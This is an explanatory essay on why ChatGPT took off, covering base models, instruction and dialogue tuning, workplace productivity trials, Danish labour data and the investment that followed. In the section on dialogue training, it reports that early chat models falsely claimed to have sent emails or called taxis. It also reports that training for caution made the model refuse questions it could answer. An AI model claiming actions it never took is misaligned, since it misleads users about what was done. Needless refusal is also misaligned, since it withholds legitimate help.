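Fu and colleagues thought that instruction tuning made the models respond to requests, but that it only unlocked an ability the base model probably already had, since OpenAI used just 77,000 instruction examples. By contrast, they thought training on code had probably given the models the ability to do complex reasoning.

By complex reasoning they mainly meant chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, if asked how much change a customer gets from £20 after buying three £4 tickets, the model first writes that the tickets cost £12 and then subtracts. By their account, GPT-3 could not do this, and text-davinci-001 did it badly even after instruction tuning. The two 002 models did it well, as did Google's PaLM, whose pretraining data also included some code.

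The amount of code makes the idea plausible. The code OpenAI had collected for the first Codex was equal to about 28% of GPT-3's pretraining data, so it could teach a model far more than a few thousand demonstrations could. The link is also intuitive, because a program solves a problem in explicit steps and a later line often depends on something defined much earlier.

Fu and colleagues called all this correlation and did not claim to know the cause. The 002 models were also trained on newer text, accepted longer inputs and possibly had more parameters, and any of these could have improved their reasoning. They proposed a cleaner test comparing three models of similar size, one trained on code, one tuned on instructions and one with neither, but nobody had yet run it.

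Later work gives the code hypothesis only partial support. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), who describe the claim as speculation, studied how code in the pretraining data affects other tasks. More code improved performance on the quarter of tasks where the models did best, but it could harm performance on purely linguistic tasks and on those that need factual knowledge. If the same holds for OpenAI's models, code might explain GPT-3.5's better reasoning, but it would not explain an improvement on every kind of request.

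Ye and colleagues compared the models more directly by running them on 21 datasets. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three prompts, for two of these. In SQuAD 1.1, the model answers questions about a passage, and in CoNLL 2003, it finds the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence.

| Model | SQuAD, no examples | SQuAD, three examples | CoNLL, no examples | CoNLL, three examples |
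|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 83 | 87 | 57–69 | 55 |
| text-davinci-001 | 73 | 85 | 19 | 36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78 | 83 | 55 | 62 |
| text-davinci-003 | 67 | 90 | 50 | 58 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55 | 80 | 43 | 58 |

The first row is the least reliable because the researchers tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items from each dataset. They tested the next two models on 1,000 items and the last two on the full datasets. On CoNLL, code-davinci-002's score without examples ranged from 57 to 69 in four runs that should have been nearly equivalent.

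Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 is the best way to isolate the effect of the base model, because OpenAI tuned both by the same method. On CoNLL, text-davinci-002 scored 36 points higher without examples and 26 points higher with three. If the new base model, GPT-3.5, had only improved how well requests without examples worked, the examples should have closed most of this gap by showing both models what to do. They closed less than a third of it, so GPT-3.5 seems to have been better at the task itself.

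The gain varied widely between datasets, though. On ACE 2005, another dataset of names, text-davinci-002 led by 23 points without examples but only 9 with them. On SQuAD the two models differed by five points without examples, which is small compared with the variation between prompts, and were about equal with examples. The tuning data may also have differed, since OpenAI told researchers that models trained by the same method were not necessarily trained on the same data. Ye and colleagues suspect that a model's score on a type of task depends heavily on whether its tuning included that type. Part of the 36 points could therefore come from extra training in finding names.

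Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is more informative about RLHF, since both are GPT-3.5 models. The newer model did slightly worse on CoNLL, worse on SQuAD without examples and better on SQuAD with them. Ye and colleagues found the two models comparable on most tasks, but text-davinci-003 was weaker at classifying sentiment and matching sentences by meaning. They concluded that RLHF made the model's answers more human-like without much improving its ability to do the tasks. OpenAI similarly found that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores.

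ChatGPT's low scores in the last row are partly due to how it phrased its answers. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo tended to answer SQuAD questions in whole sentences, which lowers an F1 score even when the answer is correct. Giving it three examples raised its score by 25 points. This improvement is also evidence against Fu and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of its ability to learn from examples in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation. At least the version sold to developers still had much of this ability.

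Overall, these results suggest that the new base model improved test performance more than RLHF did. They cannot show how much either contributed to usefulness. All the tasks have short, definite answers, and the researchers used the best prompts they could find, so the scores don't reflect how hard it was for ordinary users to get an answer at all.

### What training on conversations added

Schulman told Patel that his interest in chat came from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which a model answered questions using a web browser. Users nearly always want to ask follow-up questions, and sometimes a question is so ambiguous that the model should respond with a clarifying question. After the first version, his team therefore decided to make the next one conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5 and soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but they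 emphasized this less once they saw how much information the model could provide without browsing.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), contractors wrote whole conversations as training data, playing both the user and the assistant. They could use a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. Contractors then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI repeated the cycle of reinforcement learning several times.

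An example in the announcement shows why a conversation helps. A user pastes in part of a program and asks why it doesn't work. ChatGPT asks for more context, and the user replies that the error never appears and that something may be wrong with "the channel". A model given only this second message could do little with it. In the Playground, a user could paste the whole exchange above each new message, but few people would think to do so or want to.

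The same example also shows ChatGPT's main weakness, which was that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, as OpenAI warned in the announcement. ChatGPT suggested that the program never closed the channel, although the user's code already had a line to close it. OpenAI also wanted its models to ask what an ambiguous request meant, as ChatGPT did in this example, but admitted that they usually guessed.

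Schulman also thought chat gave the model a more coherent personality because labellers found the task clearer. This is plausible, since a clearer task should produce more consistent data, but he did not give Patel any measure of how much labellers agreed before and after the change.

He seemed most excited that chat models described their own limitations more accurately. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, because that is what a helpful assistant in a story would do. The team wrote about 30 examples, as he recalled, in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things. This generalized to many other abilities that the model lacked and the examples had not mentioned.

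Thirty examples cannot teach a model much about the world, so this is a good example of light training drawing on what the base model already knew. The model must have had some notion of what a text program can and cannot do, which its role as an agreeable assistant had overridden. The fix also mattered to users, who are worse off wrongly believing that an email was sent than knowing it wasn't.

Getting the model to recognise gaps in its factual knowledge was harder. A contractor who knows the year of a minor battle might include it in a demonstration. If the base model never learned that year, the demonstration teaches it to state dates confidently whether or not it knows them. OpenAI described this problem in the announcement and added that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly.

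ChatGPT was better than InstructGPT at spotting a false premise, at least in the example OpenAI chose. When asked about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Some of the evidence on human preferences had suggested the same effect.

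### What its makers thought they had released

The people who built ChatGPT did not regard it as a scientific breakthrough. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told MIT Technology Review, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance" (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, 2023). The reporter, who also interviewed Schulman and two colleagues, got the impression that OpenAI was still bemused by ChatGPT's success.

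Schulman told Patel that shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning. The description fits text-davinci-003. He thought putting a chat wrapper on this model would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT. The model was good at writing and poetry, but not as good at getting facts right or recognizing its limitations.

These statements are credible because the speakers had little to gain from playing down their own product, but they are the judgments of insiders who had used such models every day for years. An engineer who can write a good prompt will see little difference between a model that needs one and a model that doesn't, but the difference may be huge for somebody who has never written one. Fedus was also talking about a fundamental advance, and a product can become much more useful without one.

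Patel asked whether anybody outside OpenAI could have made ChatGPT with the company's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said "not exactly". He could not remember which models the service had offered, but if GPT-3.5 was among them, an outsider could have made something fairly close. It would have taken several rounds of training, because a model cannot perfectly imitate answers that people write from scratch. People would have had to correct the model's own answers, train it on the corrected versions, and repeat the process. This is well within a small company's means, though it would take more than a weekend.

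### Why the public noticed this one

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 days before ChatGPT, and comparing the two is the closest thing to an experiment on what drew the public. Both were GPT-3.5 models trained with RLHF, and if Schulman is right, much of the remaining difference was a chat wrapper, but only ChatGPT became a sensation. The base model and RLHF therefore cannot explain on their own why so many people started using ChatGPT at once, although both may have been necessary.

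ChatGPT differed from text-davinci-003 in its conversational training, its chat window and its price. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free during a "research preview", while text-davinci-003 was available through a paid service for developers. Comparing the two releases can't establish which of these differences mattered most, or separate their effects from those of publicity. People shared screenshots of ChatGPT, and their friends could try it right away.

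AI Dungeon was free to play on the web and had about 1.5 million monthly users by early 2021. So easy access to a language model could draw a large audience without dialogue tuning, but not one as large as ChatGPT's, at least when the model was used to tell stories. Meta's OPT, an openly available attempt to reproduce the original GPT-3, is a weaker comparison because running it took technical skill. Fu and colleagues report that many people who tried OPT thought it was bad compared with text-davinci-002.

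Dialogue was not new either. Google had published papers on two chatbots, Meena and later LaMDA. Schulman described them to Patel as closer to base models that were very good at chat. In the examples he had seen, the model mostly took on a persona for fun, and it didn't seem like a tool that could help him reorganise his code. He was judging a competitor from its papers, which may not show everything LaMDA could do. But if he was right, a model could converse fluently without being very useful, and ChatGPT's appeal depended on combining the chat format with training to carry out requests.

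Kahn compared ChatGPT with Netscape Navigator, which introduced most people to the internet in 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990. The comparison fits the part of ChatGPT's success that came from easier access, but it leaves out the changes to the model. Someone who had used text-davinci-001 in early 2022 would have found ChatGPT easier to reach and also better at several things.

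ChatGPT's popularity had several causes. The new base model improved the system's performance on at least some tasks, instruction tuning let people use it without special prompts, and dialogue training let them correct it and made it somewhat more honest about its limits. Free access let people try it for themselves. If the effects of these factors multiplied, as the success rates of the steps in a task do, dividing the credit into percentages makes little sense. Without any one of them, ChatGPT might have lost most of its audience.

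### A million users in five days

Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT reached one million users within five days, citing a tweet from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By Thompson's figures, GPT-3 took up to two years to reach a million subscribed users, so ChatGPT may have reached that number almost 150 times as fast. The two counts are not quite comparable, because signing up for a programming service takes more commitment than opening a free web page out of curiosity.

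The best-known figure is 100 million users in January 2023, two months after the launch. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) attributes it to "some estimates", which also made ChatGPT the fastest-growing internet service ever. The figure is therefore best treated as an estimate rather than a count from OpenAI's records. If both milestones are about right, the number of users doubled roughly every nine days between early December and the end of January.

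OpenAI updated ChatGPT during those weeks, but the updates did not make the model close to 100 times better. Most of the growth must have come from people hearing about a product that already existed. A plot of user numbers alone would therefore show a discontinuity that mainly reflects how quickly news spreads.

Thompson reports 1.6 billion visits to ChatGPT in March 2023, which hints that people found it useful. That would be an average of 16 visits per user if ChatGPT had 100 million users that month, or eight if it had 200 million. People who tried it out of curiosity and found it useless would have had little reason to return so often. But a visit to ask for a limerick counts the same as one that saves a programmer an afternoon, so the total doesn't measure how much value people got.

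### What OpenAI had before it released ChatGPT

OpenAI already had a better model, GPT-4, when it released ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months earlier. Its first instruction-tuned versions sometimes gave amazing answers, and people at the company were so excited that they forgot about the chat project for a while. But these versions also made things up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs", so OpenAI did not consider them ready for the public.

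Friends and family had been testing the chat assistant for some time before its release, and OpenAI's staff had watched GPT-3.5, its tuned versions and GPT-4 arrive one after another. The public got several of these steps at once at the end of November. Christiano meant this effect when he predicted that decisions about release dates would determine the size of the steps people saw.

How much earlier such an assistant could have appeared depends on how good the base model had to be. OpenAI could have given GPT-3 a chat format and light tuning in 2020, but judging by text-davinci-001, the result would have reasoned poorly and probably been much less help with code. The GPT-3.5 base model was ready about ten months before ChatGPT's release, and the team spent most of that time on the assistant itself. The company also wasn't looking for such an assistant much sooner. Schulman said that GPT-2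 had not convinced him that language models would revolutionise everything, and that he redirected his and his team's work only after GPT-3.

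## What chat assistants did for workplace productivity, 2023 onwards

Chat assistants made people more productive at some kinds of work. In trials in 2023, people with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 worked much faster and usually produced better work, although consultants did worse on a problem designed to mislead GPT-4. A customised version of GPT-3 was already helping customer-support staff two years before ChatGPT. In Denmark, chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or working hours by the end of 2024.

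### Office writing with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT within three months of its release. Between 27 January and 21 February 2023, they used the survey site Prolific to recruit 453 professionals with college degrees, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Participants could earn bonuses of up to $14 for good work.

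The first task measured how well participants already wrote. Noy and Zhang then asked a random half of them to sign up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and gave that half some guidance. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that was little use for the task, so that both groups had the same hassle.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. Graders from the same occupations, who didn't know which group had written each text, also rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher. These averages understate the benefit to people who used ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10% to 20% of the control group did. Noy and Zhang estimate that 60% to 70% of participants would use ChatGPT only if assigned to the ChatGPT group. If the whole saving came from those people, they saved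 an average of 16 to 18 minutes each.

ChatGPT helped weaker writers most. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. People with low marks on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale and finished about ten minutes sooner. Those with high marks saved about as much time, but their marks stayed the same.

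The gap narrowed mainly because ChatGPT was doing the writing, so the writers' own skill had little chance to matter. A third of the group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only about three minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not bring higher marks. ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the texts people submitted with its help.

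These tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because a short request could describe each one fully, and the writer did not need to know a particular company's products or get precise facts right. The graders may also have rewarded polished writing, as people who compare models' answers sometimes do, although that can't explain the time saved. However, 68% of the ChatGPT group had never used it before, and they benefited almost immediately, whereas the companies that built products on GPT-3 needed specialists to write their prompts.

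Noy and Zhang also asked participants whether they had used ChatGPT in their real jobs during the past week. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Both groups could have signed up at any time, so many people who would find ChatGPT useful had evidently not yet tried it, even though the number of users was growing at record speed.

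ChatGPT was less helpful in real jobs than in the experiment. Users' average rating of its usefulness fell from 4.4 out of 5 to 3.66 after two weeks. About a third of the people who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't know enough about their customers or products.

### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 on harder work. They worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, and 758 of its consultants took part. The journal article appeared in March 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, through a chat tool similar to ChatGPT.

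About half of the consultants did 18 tasks for inventing and marketing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. The other consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed complete, but their interview notes contained crucial details. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant just gave it the instructions and the documents.

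The researchers randomly assigned the consultants in each half to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. The table shows the average results.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
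| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% higher on average. The gain was only 12% to 14% when design students with footwear experience rated the creativity of the ideas from the first task. The figures are not directly comparable, because the students judged only one quality of one task, but the general business graders may have been easier to impress.

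GPT-4 seems to have narrowed the gap between consultants as well. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could be the great skill leveler for consultants* reports that performance rose by 43% among the weaker consultants and 17% among the stronger ones. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ranked consultants by their scores on a first task without AI, then compared those scores with their scores on a second task. Some of the low scorers had just had a bad day on the first task and would have improved on the second without any help. Noy and Zhang's evidence is stronger because they also measured how much the gap persisted in a control group.

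The lesson in prompting made surprisingly little difference on the shoe project. GPT-4 raised the quality score by 1.31 points without the lesson and by 1.48 with it, so consultants got 88% of the larger gain without any instruction. With GPT-3, by contrast, a carefully chosen prompt had closed nearly half of the preference gap between the base model and InstructGPT. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but this is what one would expect if post-training now provides most of the benefit that used to require expert prompts.

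On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often than those without it. Those who had taken the lesson did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance. The lesson may have made them too confident in the tool, and they also spent the least time on the problem.

Graders who did not know the correct answer nevertheless found the GPT-4 groups' arguments more coherent and persuasive, even when the consultants had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who reads such a report is less likely to notice the mistake. The result shows that people who know their job well can fail to notice when a task is beyond an assistant's abilities. It doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail at.

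### A support tool that came before ChatGPT

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a tool that helped customer-support agents at a large American software company. Their data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat. The tool processed each conversation as it happened and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

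The tool in this study was older than ChatGPT and ran on a customised version of GPT-3, though many people treat the study as evidence about ChatGPT. In August 2020 the company ran a pilot with about 50 agents, roughly half of whom got the tool, and then introduced it more widely that autumn and winter. Stanford's business school dates the main rollout to between November 2020 and February 2021. In the data, 1,636 agents used the tool, and most of them got it about two years before ChatGPT's release and about a year before OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers.

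The company could train only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the tool in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change in other agents' results over the same period. The tool helped agents solve about 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% increase on the earlier average of 1.97. Chats became nearly four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction barely changed, so the agents were not simply rushing.

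Managers decided which agents got the tool first, and those they chose were already solving more problems than the others. Ignoring differences between individual agents therefore gives an estimated gain of 24%, which is too high. Agents in the pilot were chosen at random, but the records do not identify the control group, so the researchers could only compare the 22 agents who received the tool with all their colleagues who had not. They found effects of similar size, which makes the 15% figure fairly convincing, although it doesn't come from a proper randomised trial.

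The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. The quality of the best agents' work fell slightly, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or tempted them to take the easy option. New agents who had used the tool for two months performed as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the best agents' methods to the others. Its maker had trained it on past conversations, labelled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was a top performer. Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more. Agents who had used the tool for some time also kept part of their gain during outages, when it made no suggestions, so they had probably learned something from it.

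The support tool made GPT-3 useful at work without a public chat product or OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, which complicates the idea that language models needed OpenAI's instruction tuning to become useful. But its maker did train the base model further, using the company's conversations. It also trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy and offered the right documents, by a process that Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare to the one behind InstructGPT. OpenAI did not publish that method until 2022, so it is unclear how much of this preference training the tool's first version had.

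Customer support also suited a model that continues text. The model could continue a support conversation by suggesting the agent's next reply, so agents never had to write a prompt. Copilot could continue unfinished code in the same way. Both tools were limited to one kind of work, whereas ChatGPT could help users with a press release without being customised for that task.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer experiment in customer support at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, had less favourable results. AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them solve more of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar harm to the best agents. The two studies may differ on problem-solving because the American software company's agents handled long technical conversations in which good diagnosis mattered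 a lot.

The studies show that each assistant was useful for something, but comparing their results doesn't show how quickly assistants improved. The 15% gain with GPT-3 comes from months of real work. The 40% saving of time with GPT-3.5, which means people can do 67% more tasks per hour, comes from a single half-hour task that suited ChatGPT very well.

### Pay and working hours in Denmark

If people gain this much at work, their pay or hours might change. Denmark is a good place to look, because its government keeps monthly records of both for every job. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to surveys of workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024.

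Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they had become much more productive. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss noticeably more people than other workplaces.

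Low adoption cannot be the whole explanation. About 43% of the workers had employers who encouraged chatbots, and only 6% had employers who banned them. Even where employers offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own, 41% of workers had used one for work. Where employers offered all three, 93% had used one, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving much lower, at 3% of working time, and found that little of the gain reached workers' pay. They say the savings reported in Denmark are in line with other surveys of workers, including one by Bick, Blandin and Deming. All these savings are workers' own estimates, and such estimates were not very informative in the Copilot trial.

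About 85% of users spent at least part of the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. When people fill saved time with other work, their recorded hours stay the same even if they get more done. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether workplaces were producing more. Their results are good evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or hours by late 2024, but much weaker evidence that chatbots were not useful.

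Chatbots also created work. In workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks as a result. Over a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the output or making sure that people used the tools properly, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into existing work. Some of the extra work fell on people who did not use chatbots, so a study that counts only users' savings would leave it out. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to what their students did with it.

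Some evidence pointed to larger changes to come. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Too few people had moved to affect the average. People who change jobs may also differ from those who stay in ways unrelated to AI, so chatbots did not necessarily cause the faster growth.

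Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no greater at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that had not. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies need fewer junior staff once they introduce a chatbot. AI may still have contributed in other ways, for example if companies postponed hiring because they expected to use it later.

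These records cover ChatGPT's first two years, so they don't measure the effects of the more capable systems that followed. That is still the right period for judging the effects of ChatGPT's release. If the release made office workers far more productive overall, their employers had not changed their pay or hours in response two years later.

### How a 40% saving can shrink to 3%

The trials and the Danish records are compatible. A trial measures the time saved on a task that suits the assistant, usually by people who have just received it and have good reason to use it. The time saved over a whole week also depends on how much of the week such tasks take up, how often people use the assistant for them, and how long they spend checking its work.

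The calculation below starts with the 40% saving that Noy and Zhang found. The other shares are invented.

| Step | Share remaining | Saving in all working time |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves time on a suitable task | – | 40% |
| Suitable tasks take up a quarter of the week | 25% | 10% |
| The worker uses the assistant for half of them | 50% | 5% |
| Checking and correcting uses up two fifths of the saving | 60% | 3% |

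The full calculation is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. The result matches the Danish average because of the shares chosen, and many other combinations would give the same result, but none of these shares is extreme. If a document takes an hour to write unaided, the assistant saves 24 minutes, and ten minutes of checking would use up just over two fifths of that. Noy and Zhang's participants had little reason to check, because their tasks did not require precise facts.

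The average effect across an occupation is smaller still. If half its workers use an assistant and each saves 3%, the average saving is 1.5%. If employers pass on a fifth of the saving as higher pay, each user earns 0.6% more, which is too little for the Danish study to distinguish from zero. If employers passed on all of it, the 3% rise would be outside the range consistent with the study's results. The finding about pay therefore depends as much on how employers share the gains as on how useful the assistant is.

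A better model could increase several of these shares at once. If it made fewer mistakes, its output would need less checking, and people might trust it with more of their work. Employers can also increase some of these shares without a better model. In the Danish survey, 18% of workers used chatbots daily where employers encouraged it but took no other steps, compared with 7% where employers did nothing.

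The same calculation helps explain why a large improvement in a model need not produce a jump in economic output. Suppose instruction tuning doubled the share of the working week spent on tasks an assistant could help with, from an eighth to a quarter. With the other shares unchanged, the overall saving would rise from 1.5% to 3%. Usefulness would have doubled by one measure, but each person who uses the assistant would save only 36 more minutes a week.

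### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same job. Noy and Zhang compared people using ChatGPT with people working unaided, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues did the same with GPT-4, so their results combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and the chat format. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a customised model, but no group of support agents used GPT-3 without the customisation. The gains show that the finished assistants were useful, but they don't show how much instruction tuning contributed.

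A trial could separate these effects by giving four groups of professionals the same writing task. The first group would work unaided, the second would type requests into a base model, the third would use that model with a specialist's prompts added to their requests, and the fourth would use the instruction-tuned version. If the third group did as well as the fourth, tuning would mainly have saved people from having to find a good prompt, but if the third group did much worse, tuning would have added something that prompts could not.

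The trial would also have to include time spent on failed attempts. A specialist may eventually get an excellent press release from a base model, but a marketer who gives up after three bad answers has saved no time. Benchmarks and comparisons of single answers leave out this lost time, although it may account for much of the difference between a model that can do a job and one that people find useful.

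## How ChatGPT's reception changed investment and competition

ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google within a month, and demand for AI chips rose steeply within two months. Microsoft made a large investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but the two companies had been negotiating it since before ChatGPT came out. The biggest technology companies then began to spend far more on data centres, and they plan to spend nearly five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2023. People disagree about how much of this ChatGPT caused, and about whether the researchers who developed RLHF helped to speed up the AI race.

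### Google's alarm and Microsoft's investment

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google regarded tools like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), Google greatly expanded its efforts to catch up. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help.

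Google had a lot of search revenue to lose. Kahn puts it at $120 billion for the first nine months of 2022, a rate of $160 billion a year. A tenth of that is $16 billion a year, so even a modest chance of losing it justified an expensive response. Google's engineers already knew what language models could do because they had built the chatbot LaMDA, but ChatGPT gave the company's managers evidence that the public wanted a chatbot.

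In February 2023 Microsoft introduced a chat version of its Bing search engine, and Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Both carried more risk than ChatGPT had. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that a single factual error became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right.

Microsoft's investment is a weaker example of a reaction to ChatGPT, because talks began before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and invested again in 2021. By October 2022 the companies were in "advanced talks" about more money, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported that the target date for closing the deal, according to documents sent to investors, was the end of 2022. Microsoft (2023) announced the deal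 on 23 January as the "third phase" of the partnership and did not disclose the sum. Kahn puts it at up to $10 billion, which brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion.

ChatGPT's success can't have prompted the talks in October, since even OpenAI did not foresee it. Kahn reports that early testers didn't know what to say to the chatbot, and that OpenAI set it aside for a while to try building expert chatbots for particular professions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

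ChatGPT may still have improved OpenAI's terms. A stock sale in 2021 had valued the company at nearly $20 billion, and Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* gives a valuation of $29 billion for January 2023. But by then OpenAI had also released Codex and the image generator DALL-E 2, and it already had GPT-4. The fundraising could even have influenced when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kahn mentions that a cynic might connect the two, but OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence.

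Some of the competition was older than ChatGPT too. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and it was already working on RLHF.

### Nvidia's forecast

Nvidia makes the processors that most developers use to train and run large models. On 24 May 2023 Nvidia (2023) reported quarterly revenue of $7.19 billion and forecast $11 billion for the following quarter. Mehta and Nellis (2023) reported for Reuters that the forecast was more than 50% above Wall Street's estimates. The forecast added about $200 billion to Nvidia's market value that evening.

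Nvidia's forecast is better evidence of a trigger than Microsoft's deal, because the analysts' estimates show roughly what informed people had expected. The analysts had known about GPT-3 for three years and ChatGPT for nearly six months, yet they predicted at most $7.3 billion. Nvidia attributed its forecast to a steep increase in demand related to generative AI and large language models, according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*.

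The timing is also consistent with ChatGPT having increased demand for Nvidia's chips. ChannelNews' *Nvidia Shares Soar 28% As Demand Surges For AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Reuters that new demand was "incredibly steep" in January, after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's in March. Nvidia had started full production of its new AI chips in August 2022, so it did not develop them in response to ChatGPT, but it could not have met the demand so quickly without them.

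### Capital spending and revenue to 2026

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The table shows the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The figures from 2023 onwards come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on the previous year |
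|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $158 billion (different source) | – |
| 2023 | $155 billion | Roughly none |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% |
| 2026, planned in July | $735–750 billion | +77% to +80% |

The 2022 figure is less certain. It comes from the broker BestBrokers, as reported in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, and may cover a slightly different group of companies. But BestBrokers' 2025 total of $411 billion is close to the $416 billion in the table, so the two series are probably similar.

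If so, total spending hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT, even as Nvidia's orders rose sharply. The companies may have first moved money to AI from other projects and only later increased their budgets. They raised their spending plans again during 2026, from about $640 billion in January.

The research firm CreditSights estimates that AI accounts for about 75% of the 2026 capex total, or some $540 billion, according to Silicon Canals. The research group Epoch AI says that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Growth in capex is therefore only a rough guide to growth in the computing power used for the most advanced models.

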